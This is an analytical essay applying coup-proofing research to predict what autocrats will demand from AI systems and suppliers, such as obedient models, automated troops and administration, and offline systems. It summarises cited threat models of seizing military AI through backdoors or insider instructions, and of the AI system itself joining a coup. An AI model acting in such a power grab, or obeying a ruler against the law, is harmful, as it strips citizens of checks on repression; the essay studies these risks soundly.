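# What coup-proofing research predicts rulers will demand from AI systems

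## What coup-proofing is and how it becomes a prediction about AI

Coup-proofing is political scientists' term for the measures a ruler takes to prevent a coup by his own armed forces and officials. A ruler here means an autocrat or a leader trying to become one, whether or not he won an election. He may fill sensitive posts with relatives, keep a second army beside the regular one, or set his security agencies to watch each other. Governments now give some of the work of soldiers, police and clerks to artificial intelligence, and a ruler who has spent years arranging his people so that they cannot remove him will presumably have preferences about the AI too. The research covers only human subordinates, so predictions about those preferences are inferences, but it is fairly detailed and offers a starting point.

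A ruler needs armed people and officials to guard the palace and put down revolts, but they can also remove him. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) write in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that forces strong enough to protect the state also threaten it. They think the usual reasoning from this dilemma is flawed, because soldiers who topple a government must then deal with its enemies themselves, which can keep them loyal when those enemies are strong. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers who don't remove the ruler themselves can still decline to defend him when a crowd or a rebel army comes for him.

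*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence step by step, treats both options as a check on government. A state cannot antagonise its security forces too much, and automating those forces would weaken the check. Non-autocratic governments worry about their armies too. Powell (2012) notes in *Coups and Conflict* that the United States cut the Continental Army to 700 men within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, and soon afterwards to 80 privates and a few officers, who guarded stores at Fort Pitt and West Point.

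### Coups from below and from the top

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by people inside the state to seize executive power. This definition follows Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), whose dataset is still updated. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, which lasted three days, counts as a failure. They exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments have reason to invent or exaggerate them to justify repression. Governments may likewise invent or exaggerate a coup threat to justify an AI system they say they need to prevent one.

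In an executive coup, a leader already in office seizes power by removing the legal limits on his own authority. Powell and Thyne exclude 52 such cases from the events they checked because the leader himself makes the attempt. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, collected these cases and verified 147 between 1950 and 2022. He calls them self-coups and counts only sudden, illegal ones, leaving out slow takeovers. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, list half a dozen names for leaders' expansions of power and find little agreement about the concept.

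Both kinds of coup matter for AI because both depend on what subordinates do. An ordinary coup needs officers who will act against the ruler. An executive coup needs officers and officials who will go along with him, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. So an AI system that obeys the ruler without question would help protect him from an ordinary coup and help him carry out an executive one.

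### Quinlivan's five elements

The most influential description of coup-proofing is James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999), which defines it as "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup". Quinlivan, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria and found the same five elements in all three. For AI, it makes sense to extend the definition to officials as well as soldiers, since software can replace both.

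One method is to rely on special loyalties. Rulers fill sensitive posts from what Quinlivan calls a "community of trust", a family, tribe or sect whose members will act together. In Iraq that community centred on Saddam Hussein's relatives and his home town of Tikrit. The ruling Baath Party's files recorded each member's tribe, and Saddam used them to put trusted men in key positions and move doubtful ones to the edges. This embarrassed the leadership enough that in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that revealed their tribe or home town. Choosing and promoting people for their loyalty, even when they are less competent, is called loyalty selection. A small community can fill the key posts this way but has too few people to man a large army.

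Rulers therefore use parallel forces, which are armed forces outside the regular military's command that would resist a coup. This practice is called counterbalancing, and each such force is a counterweight. Saudi Arabia's is the National Guard, which recruits from the tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, during a revolt in 1929. After a defence survey in 1974, the Saudis stationed the regular army in new military cities near the borders and placed Guard garrisons between it and the capital. According to Quinlivan, a counterweight must be able to fight near the palace, but it does not have to win a civil war. It should also answer to the ruler through a channel that bypasses the defence ministry.

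Rulers also multiply security agencies, give them overlapping jobs and have each report separately to the top. Iraq's regime added agencies after its only security chief, Nazim Kzar, came close to overthrowing it in June 1973 despite poor organisation and little political support.

The fourth element is expertise in the regular army. Iraq, like the other two states, built a full system of military schools, from cadet academy to staff college, even though better officers might seem more dangerous to a nervous ruler. Quinlivan argues that trained officers understand how much force a coup would take. Facing a counterweight they may have to defeat, they want more units on their side, which requires more conspirators and more messages and makes the plot easier to detect.

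Rulers use money to pay for their other coup-proofing measures and to buy loyalty directly. Syria had less money than the two oil states, so its government rewarded loyalty with things it controlled, such as import licences, and let security officials profit from smuggling.

How well does it work? Quinlivan reports 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. Syria alone had fifteen successful ones between 1949 and 1970. Then attempts became much rarer in Syria and Iraq. Hafez al-Asad took Syria in November 1970 and Saddam became president of Iraq in 1979, and both were still in office when Quinlivan wrote. (Saddam eventually fell to a foreign invasion in 2003, and the Asad family to a rebel offensive in 2024. Neither fell to a coup.)

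That is suggestive, but we can't tell from three regimes picked because they survived whether coup-proofing saved them. Quinlivan also lists other reasons for the decline, including the officer corps' loss of prestige after military defeats. Powell provides better evidence. He tested coup-proofing statistically on data from 1961 to 2008 and concluded that it prevents coups. He sorts the methods by whether they reduce soldiers' willingness to attempt a coup or their ability to carry one out. This distinction is also useful for software.

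Rulers knowingly give up fighting power for this protection. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Syria received several hundred new Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave its T-62s to the brigades that led the attack, but Syria gave its T-62s to the Republican Guards and two divisions it held back, and the divisions that made the initial assault used older equipment. If rulers behave the same way when they buy AI, some of them will accept a less capable system that they think cannot be turned against them.

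### The AI terms

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on examples or tasks, score the results, and have a computer adjust the weights to make better-scoring outputs more likely. Retraining means doing more of this to a finished model, which can change its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and retrain the model without asking the company that made it.

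Many customers never have a copy of the model's weights. They use the model over a network through the company that supplies it (the provider), which can cut them off or substitute another version.

Some developers write a model specification, a statement of how the model should behave, and train the model to follow it. A refusal is an output in which the model declines a request. Refusals come largely from training, so retraining can remove them. Model behaviour is the wider term for whatever a trained model tends to do without being told each time, such as refusing an unlawful order. Deployment controls are the rules, contract terms and institutional checks outside the model that govern who may use or change an AI system, and how.

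### Four questions

A finding about colonels does not transfer to software by itself. Four questions make the step explicit, and they apply to each coup-proofing practice in turn:

1. What problem with human subordinates does the practice solve?
2. Does an AI system have that problem?
3. What request to an AI supplier follows?
4. What observation would count against the prediction?

Political scientists have evidence, some of it good, about the problem rulers have with subordinates. Whether an AI system has the same problem is mostly an engineering question. What rulers will request is inferred from those two answers, and the inference can be wrong even if both answers are right, for instance because a ruler does not understand what he is buying. That is why the fourth question is whether rulers who have just survived a coup attempt want different things from AI suppliers than leaders who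 have never feared one. If they want the same things, coup-proofing does not explain their choices.

The questions also apply to elected governments. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems that enable authoritarianism, found that the features responsible do not correspond neatly to regime type. These features included heavy reliance on automation and gaps in oversight, and did not depend on especially accurate or advanced AI. A test limited to dictators or to the most powerful models would therefore miss much of what enables authoritarianism.

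### How software differs from soldiers

A brigade is several thousand people, each of whom may respond differently to an order. Quinlivan describes a case from Syria in 1984, when Hafez al-Asad, recovering from a serious illness, had come to suspect his brother Rifaat, who commanded the largest force in Damascus. During the stand-off, the sheikhs of one Alawite group reportedly told their followers to quit Rifaat's units, and Rifaat eventually backed down. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, share the same weights, so they respond to the same input in much the same way, though usually with some randomness. Someone who can get one copy to follow an unlawful order can probably get them all to follow it, and a refusal that holds in one copy will tend to hold in the rest.

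A model's obedience also has a different source from an officer's. An officer's loyalty may rest on kinship, pay, fear or guilt. Quinlivan notes that Iraqi security men had taken part in so many of the regime's abuses that they could not change sides in a coup and expect to live. A model's obedience comes from training, and any technician who has the weights, whether he works for the ruler or for the ruler's enemy, can change it by retraining the model far faster than anyone can raise a loyal officer.

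*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that these differences will make authoritarian states less secure. It reasons that "machine loyalty" will be no loyalty at all, because nobody can jail an AI agent and the agent has none of the psychology that makes people fear punishment. It seems right that threats and favours won't work on software. The conclusion is less convincing, because a ruler only needs the machine to follow his orders and nobody else's, and training might achieve that without affection or any psychology to speak of. The objection still applies if the training fails and the system acts against him.

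A general commands because people recognise his rank and choose to follow him, whereas an AI system is controlled by whoever holds its credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and administrator accounts that let a person instruct or change it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways to take over the AI systems that run an automated military, including backdoors (hidden ways in) and instructions that insiders insert. The danger could come from a foreign enemy, from people at the companies that build the systems, or from those already in power. Unlike a bombing raid, such a cyberattack could give the attacker a working force. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies chiefly because such armies often outlive the regime and so have little reason to save it. Software would outlive a regime even more easily, and whoever got the credentials next could use it.

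So AI may change whom a ruler has to fear. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which deals with AI that companies use internally, argues that a coup with advanced AI could need only a small group, whereas older coups needed many conspirators. It lists the possible actors as the AI system itself, people with privileged access, and people with rogue access. For a ruler, those people would likely include developers, administrators and suppliers. A lone administrator of his AI systems would be in roughly the same position as Kzar in 1973.

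Whether an AI system has the problem must therefore be considered separately for the model and for the people around it. For example, rulers pay soldiers well because soldiers can sell their support to somebody else. A model cannot be paid or bribed, but its administrators can, and its supplier may have other customers to please. A ruler will therefore probably want a supplier who depends on him, perhaps through exclusive contracts or other favours that he can withdraw, much as Syria used import licences. If rulers at high risk of a coup bought their most sensitive systems by open tender, from companies with no stake in the ruler's survival, that would count against the prediction.

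Quinlivan reasons that training officers deters coups, because a properly planned coup takes many people and many messages, but he does not measure this effect. A capable AI system used as a planner could do the work of a staff, so a skilled officer would need to confide in fewer people. A ruler who was happy to send his colonels to staff college might therefore want to keep the best planning models away from them, and ask the supplier for accounts that only he can grant. This prediction would be weakened if a ruler who had recently faced a coup attempt gave the commanders around his capital unrestricted access to such models.

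## Demand for machines that replace soldiers and officials

A ruler who trusts only his own community soon runs short of recruits. Quinlivan calculated the limit for Syria, whose ruling family came from the Alawites, a religious minority of about 12% of the population. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4% of all Syrians. If the Alawites had the same mix of ages, putting every Alawite man of that age into the security forces would give the regime at most 13.7 Alawite guards per 1,000 Syrians. Including men up to 49 would raise the figure to 18.4.

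Whether 13.7 is enough depends on how restless the country is. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people. Where security forces have to impose order, as in Northern Ireland during its long conflict, Quinlivan estimates they may need as many as 20 per 1,000. The Alawites could therefore supply several times the police a quiet Syria would need, but too few to control a rebellious Syria alone. Staffing a field army is harder still. A community with Iraq's age structure needs more than 70,000 members to supply the roughly 10,000 lower-ranking men of a single division, and again every man of the right age has to serve.

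In practice they don't all serve. By the time rebels drove out Bashar al-Asad, Hafez's son, in December 2024, more than 30,000 young Alawite men from the coast had evaded conscription, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army*. *Alawites Under Threat in Syria?* (Balanche 2024) estimates that a third of all Alawite men aged 20 to 50 died in combat. In Citizen Digital's *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, a conscript recalls that his outpost near Idlib had three soldiers instead of nine, after some of the others bribed their commanders to avoid serving.

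### The arithmetic with machines

Extending the same calculation gives a rough idea of what a ruler would gain from automation. This extension is illustrative and is not Quinlivan's. It uses his upper figure of 20 posts per 1,000 people and assumes that every man aged 20 to 39 in the trusted group serves, that one machine replaces one man, and that the machines need no trusted people to run them.

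With Syria's share of young men, the group must be about 17.5% of the population to fill every post without machines. If machines fill three quarters of the posts, people have to fill only 5 per 1,000, and the group can be about 4.4%. Saddam Hussein's tribe was about 0.1% of Iraqis, and 13.9% of Iraqis were men of that age, so the tribe could supply 0.14 men per 1,000 people, and machines would have to fill about 99.3% of the posts.

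The population shares in this table are Quinlivan's, and the last two columns are the illustration.

| Trusted group | Share of population | Most men aged 20–39 per 1,000 people | Posts machines must fill if every man serves | Posts machines must fill if half serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam's tribe, Iraq | 0.1% | 0.14 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Al-Saud family, Saudi Arabia | 0.2% | 0.29 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
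| Alawites, Syria | 12% | 13.7 | 31.6% | 65.8% |
| Sunni Arabs, Iraq | 20% | 27.8 | none | 30.5% |

Partial automation would help a ruler who can draw on a sizeable sect more than one who trusts only his relatives, who would still have to recruit outsiders until machines did nearly everything. If scarce loyalists drive demand, the keenest early buyers should be rulers with mid-sized trusted groups, who could stop relying on outsiders once machines filled a third or a half of the posts. In calm times the shortage mostly disappears (at 2 posts per 1,000 people, a group making up 1.8% of the population is enough), so these rulers would be buying the machines in case of a revolt.

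The weakest assumption is that machines need no trusted people. If every five machines need one trusted person to operate and repair them, and three quarters of the posts are automated, the group must be 7.0% of the population rather than 4.4%. Saddam's tribe would be far too small to meet this requirement. Even with every post automated, each trusted man would have to look after about 144 machines.

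### Soldiers who will not fire

Having enough men doesn't help a ruler if they refuse to shoot. Barany (2011), in *The Role of the Military*, cites an estimate that Egypt's police and security apparatus had as many as 1.4 million people, or about 17 for every 1,000 Egyptians, not far below the Northern Irish level. President Hosni Mubarak still fell in less than three weeks in early 2011 because his army would not save him.

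Barany compares six Arab states that faced mass protests that year. All six rulers ordered their forces to suppress the protests, with lethal force if necessary, but their regular armies responded in different ways. He therefore rejects the suggestion, made by some commentators, that the revolts succeeded where rulers were unwilling to kill.

Tunisia's president, Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, had kept his army small, modestly funded and out of politics, and relied on much larger security agencies under the Interior Ministry. When those agencies could not stop the demonstrations, he ordered the army chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, to send troops. Ammar refused and soon placed his men between the security units and the crowd. In Barany's view, the army had no particular stake in the regime and so no strong reason to shoot Tunisians for it.

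Egypt's generals waited to see which way the uprising went, then pushed Mubarak out, even though they did have a stake in his regime. They ran businesses whose revenue the state did not oversee, and they received $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. But they despised Mubarak's son and likely successor, resented the privileges of the police, and commanded conscripts with so many ties to society that many would probably have disobeyed an order to fire on protesters.

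The armies of Bahrain and Syria fired on protesters. Bahrain's army is a Sunni force protecting a Sunni royal family in a mostly Shia country. It hires some of its officers and sergeants abroad, and during the protests a thousand Saudi troops and five hundred police from the United Arab Emirates came to help. Rulers have long used foreigners to avoid relying on soldiers who may refuse to fire on their own relatives, and machines might solve the same problem.

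Much of Syria's army, which looks loyal in this comparison, stayed in barracks. To guard against defections, Asad deployed only the most loyal troops, according to Holliday's *The Syrian Army* (2013). The Middle East Institute reports that the regime also attached companies and battalions from its mostly Alawite elite formations to ordinary units to keep those units from defecting. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) relays a claim that the army could deploy no more than a third of its 220,000 soldiers at the start of the war. A third would be between three and four soldiers for every 1,000 Syrians, not counting police, intelligence services and militias.

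In Libya and Yemen the armies split. Muammar Qadhafi handed out cash, held commanders' families hostage and allegedly brought in mercenaries, yet almost all the army and air force units around Benghazi and Tobruk defected. In Yemen, after security forces killed 52 protesters on 18 March, General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar changed sides and a dozen other generals joined him. Al-Ahmar belonged to the president's tribe, so even senior commanders from a ruler's community of trust can defect.

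Bou Nassif's *Endgames* attributes these differences to how each ruler had coup-proofed. Officers of any rank who share the ruler's sect or ethnic group tend to stay loyal, and will act against people from other groups. Paying off the generals gives their subordinates little reason to obey. Counterbalancing the army with the police or another favoured force works against coups, but it unites officers in resentment of that force and makes them more likely to abandon the ruler during mass protests. On this account, Ben Ali's protection against his army helped cause its refusal to defend him, which ended his rule.

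Six countries is a small sample, and both authors explain events whose outcome they already knew. Barany also lists other influences on the generals, such as the prospect of foreign intervention. Still, the refusals themselves are well documented, and they are the second reason a ruler might want machines.

The Syrian and Tunisian cases suggest that different rulers need different machines. According to the Belfer Center, Syria's top commanders stayed loyal while many lower-ranking personnel joined the resistance or left the country. Asad could have used robots to replace privates. In Tunisia, robots in General Ammar's army would not have helped Ben Ali, because Ammar would have refused to send them, just as he refused to send soldiers. Ben Ali needed a force he could command without a general. A ruler in his position would probably ask a supplier for systems that a handful of people can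 operate from a building he controls, and would care less about how many infantrymen each system replaces.

### From armed drones to automated government

Scholars had begun to make this argument about weapons by 2016. In March of that year, Heather Roff wrote a post for the political science blog Duck of Minerva on why authoritarian governments would want autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Most of the debate concerned the use of these weapons in war, but Roff thought authoritarian governments would have strong reasons to use them at home.

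Roff started from a theory of political survival in which a leader stays in power by rewarding a "winning coalition", the group whose support he needs. Police and militiamen expect pay and status, and may turn on a leader who stops providing them. Weapons linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity could do some of their work without any reward. Roff considered the objection that a state still needs institutions full of people. She replied that all rulers so far had depended on people for repression, so past experience might be a poor guide.

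A reader's comment under the post made a more modest argument that still holds up. Even if riot-control robots needed a lot of remote supervision, there could be fewer operators than riot police, and digital records would make them easier to monitor. The operators could also work together in a few places, where a small number of armed loyalists could control many unarmed operators who might otherwise refuse orders. The robots don't have to be autonomous for this to work.

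Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, made a similar argument about remotely piloted drones. Autocrats have often failed to put down protests because many troops would not fire on fellow citizens, and drones reduce the number of people an autocrat has to persuade. They expected the drones of the time to matter little in wars between states, whose air defences could shoot them down, but more in domestic repression. They also quoted Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, who said that authoritarian regimes that distrust their people "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

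Most of this is reasoning about incentives, but Horowitz and his co-authors point to one empirical finding, that autocratic leaders are especially likely to seek armed drones. That finding fits the prediction, although an autocrat may want drones to fight insurgents or impress his neighbours. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that military AI appeals to democracies because it puts fewer soldiers at risk, and to autocracies because they do not trust their people. So we can infer little about a government's motive from its purchase of a drone fleet.

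By 2025 the argument had spread from weapons to the whole state. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people apply the law as well as enforce it, and that their judgement softens its literal requirements. It lists control among the reasons governments will adopt AI, because AI systems that a government successfully controls, unlike officials, do not take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats "loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies" as a single danger, since a dictator who had both would no longer need supporters who could desert him. He could also save a copy of a loyal model and regularly replace his AI workforce with new copies of it, so that its loyalty never drifted.

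Both papers mostly describe AI that is more capable than today's, and their arguments depend heavily on the condition "successfully controls". But automating clerical work doesn't require robots, and below the key posts a ruler depends on officials he has never met. A leader who wants to cancel an election he expects to lose needs people to strike names from the voter roll, freeze the opposition's bank accounts and draw up the arrest lists. Each job passes through clerks who can refuse, stall or call a journalist. Software that did all three jobs at the request of one office would remove those chances to resist. Automated administration is therefore most useful to a leader planning an executive coup, while automated troops matter more to one who expects a revolt.

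### How far armies and police have automated

Machines have gone furthest in replacing soldiers in the war in Ukraine. *War by Other Means* (Severini 2026) describes an attack near the town of Lyptsi in December 2024, in which a Ukrainian National Guard brigade sent only machines onto the battlefield. Ground vehicles with machine guns advanced with support from armed aerial drones. They overran Russian positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter. Ground vehicles and drones together can now take and hold territory, at least on a small scale. Horowitz and his co-authors had expected in 2016 that drones would be unable to do so.

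Soldiers piloted the machines at Lyptsi, however, so the attack still needed people, although it kept them out of danger. Severini does not say how many pilots, mechanics and planners it took. Most such systems need a constant radio link, which the enemy can jam, and both armies now fly some drones on thin fibre-optic cables, which limit their range. Both have also fielded fully autonomous drones, which have killed soldiers but have only begun to affect strategy. Severini expects machines to take over more of the fighting while people move into maintenance, refinement and training. Horowitz likewise expected armies that adopt AI to need new kinds of specialist, including staff who check that the systems are reliable.

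This only partly reduces a ruler's dependence on loyal men. Lyptsi shows that he could keep them away from the crowd, but it doesn't support the assumption in the illustration above that he could manage with a quarter as many.

Police work is also harder to automate than an assault on a trench. An officer in a restless city searches homes, questions people and makes arrests, none of which an exploding drone can do. In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive on a bomb-disposal robot. The case prompted many articles about armed robots, but CNAS's *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016) notes that a person was piloting the robot. A ruler could automate surveillance and the threat of force well before he could automate arrests. He might decide that this is enough if people stay at home because they expect a drone overhead.

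These machines should also work better against a revolt than against a coup, because a mutinous tank brigade may well have jammers and anti-aircraft guns, which protesters rarely have. Quinlivan argues that a force meant to counterbalance the regular army needs similar equipment for plotters to take it seriously. For now, a ruler would therefore be wise to buy drones for use against protesters and keep human guards at the palace. If rulers who fear their officers were already replacing their palace guards with machines, either this reasoning would be wrong or the machines would be better than the fighting in Ukraine suggests.

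### Technicians and suppliers

The main objection is that automation only changes whom the ruler depends on. Severini argues that as machines replace soldiers, power shifts from the public to the companies that build and maintain the machines. In one of his examples, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, denied Ukraine the use of it in waters off Crimea. In another, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled during the recent Iran war over which subscription tier the military needed to control its drones, and as a result each drone cost twice as much. A government could nationalise such a company, but Severini doubts that this would work, because the government needs the staff's ability to keep innovating, and the staff could leave.

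His other examples show suppliers with less power. Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over the work. Anthropic got into a dispute with the US Department of War about AI in autonomous weapons, but the military kept using its model, Claude, in strikes on Iran. A supplier's objection does not stop a government that can find another supplier or keep using what it has. Both cases also come from the United States, where companies can take the government to court. An autocrat's domestic suppliers would presumably find it harder to refuse.

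Bou Nassif notes that the final confrontation between a ruler and a crowd is usually short: a few days in Romania in 1989, a few weeks in Egypt, a few months in East Germany. Withholding spare parts and software updates will not disable a drone fleet in a few days, but a company that can switch off a network connection or an account can do so immediately. Suppliers therefore have leverage over a ruler in a crisis if his machines depend from hour to hour on something outside his control, but much less if the machines run on his own computers and he has spare parts in stock.

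Technicians usually work closer to the ruler than suppliers do, and the ruler can watch them. They are also unarmed, so they cannot storm the palace as soldiers could. But some of them can disable the machines or turn them on other people, and Quinlivan would call their positions coup-critical. The ruler needs loyalists in those jobs but can hire almost anyone for routine maintenance, so fewer trusted people are needed to run the machines than the earlier calculation implied.

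So the objection holds where a few technicians or an outside company can stop the machines and the ruler cannot replace them before the crisis ends. A ruler who understands this will want machines that work without a connection to the manufacturer, and he will want the manufacturer to train technicians he has chosen. He may also divide the work among several suppliers. An army that expects an enemy to jam its communications has good reason to want the first two as well, so where the machines are sent helps show why a ruler wants them. Ukraine, which is short of soldiers of every kind, sends its robots to the front. A ruler who is short only of soldiers he trusts can be expected to send his to the capital, to replace conscripts from the communities he fears. If such rulers put no larger a share of their machines there than other governments facing similar foreign threats, a shortage of loyal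 soldiers is probably not driving the demand.

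## Demand for AI that obeys the ruler before the law

A ruler who replaces conscripts with machines must still decide how capable the machines should be and whose orders they should put first. The most capable general or minister is often the riskiest to trust, so many rulers have chosen less capable ones. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. Whether it applies to AI depends on why capable people are less loyal, and researchers have given several reasons.

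### What a competent adviser can see

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built the first formal model of the trade-off in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). It has three players: a dictator, the vizier (chief adviser) he hires, and a rival who wants to replace him. In outline, the game runs like this:

1. The dictator hires a vizier and chooses how competent he will be.
2. A rival offers the vizier a reward for helping to overthrow the dictator.
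3. The vizier estimates whether the plot would succeed. A competent vizier does this well, and a mediocre one does it badly.
4. The vizier stays loyal or joins the plot.
5. If the plot fails, the dictator punishes the vizier for joining it. If it succeeds, the rival rewards him.

A competent vizier can be more dangerous to a ruler than a mediocre one, even if he is no greedier or less grateful, because he can tell when the ruler is weak and wait until then to betray him. A mediocre vizier can't tell a doomed ruler from a secure one, so treason is always a gamble for him. Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* describes a later model with the same kind of adviser, who can see which opponents are most likely to topple the leader and may switch sides before that happens.

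As an invented example, suppose an adviser's job is worth 10 to him, a successful betrayal is worth 20, and a failed one costs him 40. The rival cannot win without him. With his help, the rival wins if the ruler is weak, which is the case 30% of the time, and loses if the ruler is strong. If the adviser thinks the chance that the ruler is weak is *p*, betrayal is worth 20*p* − 40(1 − *p*) to him. That exceeds the 10 his job is worth only when *p* is above about 83%.

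An adviser who reads the ruler's strength correctly 70% of the time never gets that sure. When he judges the ruler weak, there is only a 50% chance that he is right, because he mistakes many strong rulers for weak ones. An adviser who reads the ruler correctly 95% of the time can be 89% sure that the ruler is weak, which is enough for him to betray the ruler.

| How often the adviser reads the ruler correctly | How sure he is when the ruler looks weak | What he then does | Chance that the ruler falls | Penalty needed to keep him loyal |
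|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | Stays loyal | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 79% | Stays loyal | 0% | 29 |
| 95% | 89% | Betrays | 28.5% | 71 |
| 99% | 98% | Betrays | 29.7% | 414 |
| 100% | 100% | Betrays | 30% | No penalty is enough |

The last column shows why threats work badly on able people. A ruler can punish a traitor only if he is still in power, so the penalty matters to an adviser only to the extent that he may be wrong about whether the plot will succeed. Raising the penalty from 40 to 75 would keep the 95% adviser loyal, but it would have no effect on an adviser who is never wrong, because he betrays only rulers who are about to lose power.

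The ruler has to weigh this danger against what the adviser contributes. Suppose staying in office is worth 100 to the ruler, and the 95% adviser would add 20 by running the country better. The ruler then has a 71.5% chance of getting 120, which is worth about 86, while a mediocre adviser gives him a safe 100. But if the ruler were weak only 10% of the time, the same adviser would be only 68% sure that the ruler was weak after seeing signs of weakness, and would stay loyal, so a secure ruler gets the full 120. Egorov and Sonin likewise conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators have the most reason to hire mediocrities.

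In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two researchers called their work a "toy model" that is useful for a rough idea but often impractical for precise forecasts. This limitation applies even more to the invented numbers here.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach previews a newer model, developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which a deputy may seize power for himself. Rulers in the model generally choose someone neither too incompetent nor too competent, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. More competent rulers can risk more competent deputies, as Kemal Atatürk did in Turkey with İsmet İnönü. The least competent rulers hire nobody, because the share of the spoils needed to keep a deputy from staging a coup would exceed the value of his help. Idi Amin ruled Uganda for eight years without a regular right-hand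 man and often served as his own defence minister.

McMahon and Slantchev disagree, arguing that a ruler always gains from skilled guardians and should control them by limiting their resources. He will therefore hire incompetent guardians only if he mistakes them for competent ones. Scharpf and Gläßel note in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2019) that nobody has tested either mechanism systematically because the parts are so hard to quantify.

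### Careers under the next ruler

An able subordinate may also be less loyal because he can expect to find work after the ruler falls. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who performs a job, such as running the economy, and chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of surviving. If the dictator falls, a later one may hire him. In the model, less competent subordinates are more loyal.

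This subordinate can just do less to save his employer, without having to foresee anything or join a plot. Zakharov finds that dictators who care more about economic performance hire more competent people and have shorter tenures, while those who care more about the future hire incompetent people more often. If that is right, a long reign is not evidence of good economic management.

Scharpf and Gläßel provide some evidence on who takes the jobs that matter most to a regime's survival. They studied Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of Argentina's campaign of kidnapping and murder between 1975 and 1983. Their data cover all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 served in the battalion. They tested whether an officer's rank in his graduating class predicted whether he joined, controlling for his branch of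 the army, his age on entering the academy, literacy in his home province and how much of his training took place under military rule.

For an average infantry officer, the estimated chance of serving in the battalion was 2.5% if he had graduated top of his class and 9% (95% range: 5% to 14%) if he had graduated bottom. Under its "up or out" system, the army forced officers to retire if it repeatedly passed them over for promotion, and poor graduates were most at risk. Officers who served in the battalion had careers that lasted an average of 16 months longer than those of similar officers who never joined. Within the battalion, the weaker graduates were also more likely to start in the department that carried out the kidnappings.

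This supports the idea that people with poor prospects do a regime's worst work. Scharpf and Gläßel did not measure whether these officers were more loyal in a crisis. Officers could ask to join, so the pattern partly reflects who volunteered, although the general staff decided whom to accept. Class rank also leaves most of the variation unexplained, since more than nine in ten officers served elsewhere even at the bottom of the class. Argentina's army promoted on merit and had no strong ethnic divisions, and in other regimes, commanders of rival agencies may put more weight on competence.

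Scharpf thinks the same career pressure matters in democracies. The University of Copenhagen (2026), announcing a book on this research, reports that he sees it at the US immigration agency ICE and at the FBI because of staff cuts and changes in recruitment.

In the Argentine army, the best graduates had better chances of advanced training and promotion to general, while the battalion drew more heavily on the worst. A government could divide its software in the same way, using the most capable models for tax or weather forecasts and more controllable ones to guard the ruler.

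### Armies that stand aside

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the vizier betrays the ruler by helping to overthrow him. An army can also betray him by staying in its barracks while protesters or rebels overthrow him. Paine treats these as two forms of disloyalty, a coup and a defection, and argues that the possibility of defection changes what a ruler should want from his army.

The older theory was that rulers put loyalty first until they face a strong enemy outside the regime, and then put competence first because they need to win. Paine objects that the next government will also need soldiers, so a competent army has little reason to risk itself for the present ruler. In 2011, for example, Egypt's generals declined to save the president and outlasted him.

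Suppose a poorly trained army always fights for the ruler and wins half the time, while a well-trained army wins 90% of the time if it fights. The well-trained army is better for the ruler only if it fights for him more than about 56% of the time. A more dangerous enemy makes skill more valuable, but does not by itself make the skilled army fight.

Paine therefore finds that rulers prefer a competent army only when the outside threat is large enough and the army's prospects after a change of regime are poor enough. Paine's appendix sets a threshold for each condition. Both tend to hold only when the enemy is a radical movement that threatens the whole elite. Officers who expect the rebels to destroy them along with the ruler have good reason to defend him.

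McMahon and Slantchev are more optimistic for the ruler than Paine is, because soldiers in their model would have to fight the enemy themselves after a coup. In Paine's model, soldiers can let the enemy win and serve under it. The disagreement is largely about which kind of enemy a ruler faces, since officers could not expect to serve under an invader or revolutionary who means to disband the army.

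### Does software have these reasons to betray?

Rulers cannot see loyalty directly, and ability gives subordinates both opportunities and reasons to leave. It helps to consider separately whether each of these factors applies to an AI system.

Zakharov's reason mostly doesn't apply to the model, but it still applies to the supplier. A leading AI company can sell to the next government, while a weaker one may depend on the ruler's contracts, like an Argentine officer facing early retirement. A nervous ruler might therefore choose the weaker company even when the better one is willing to sell.

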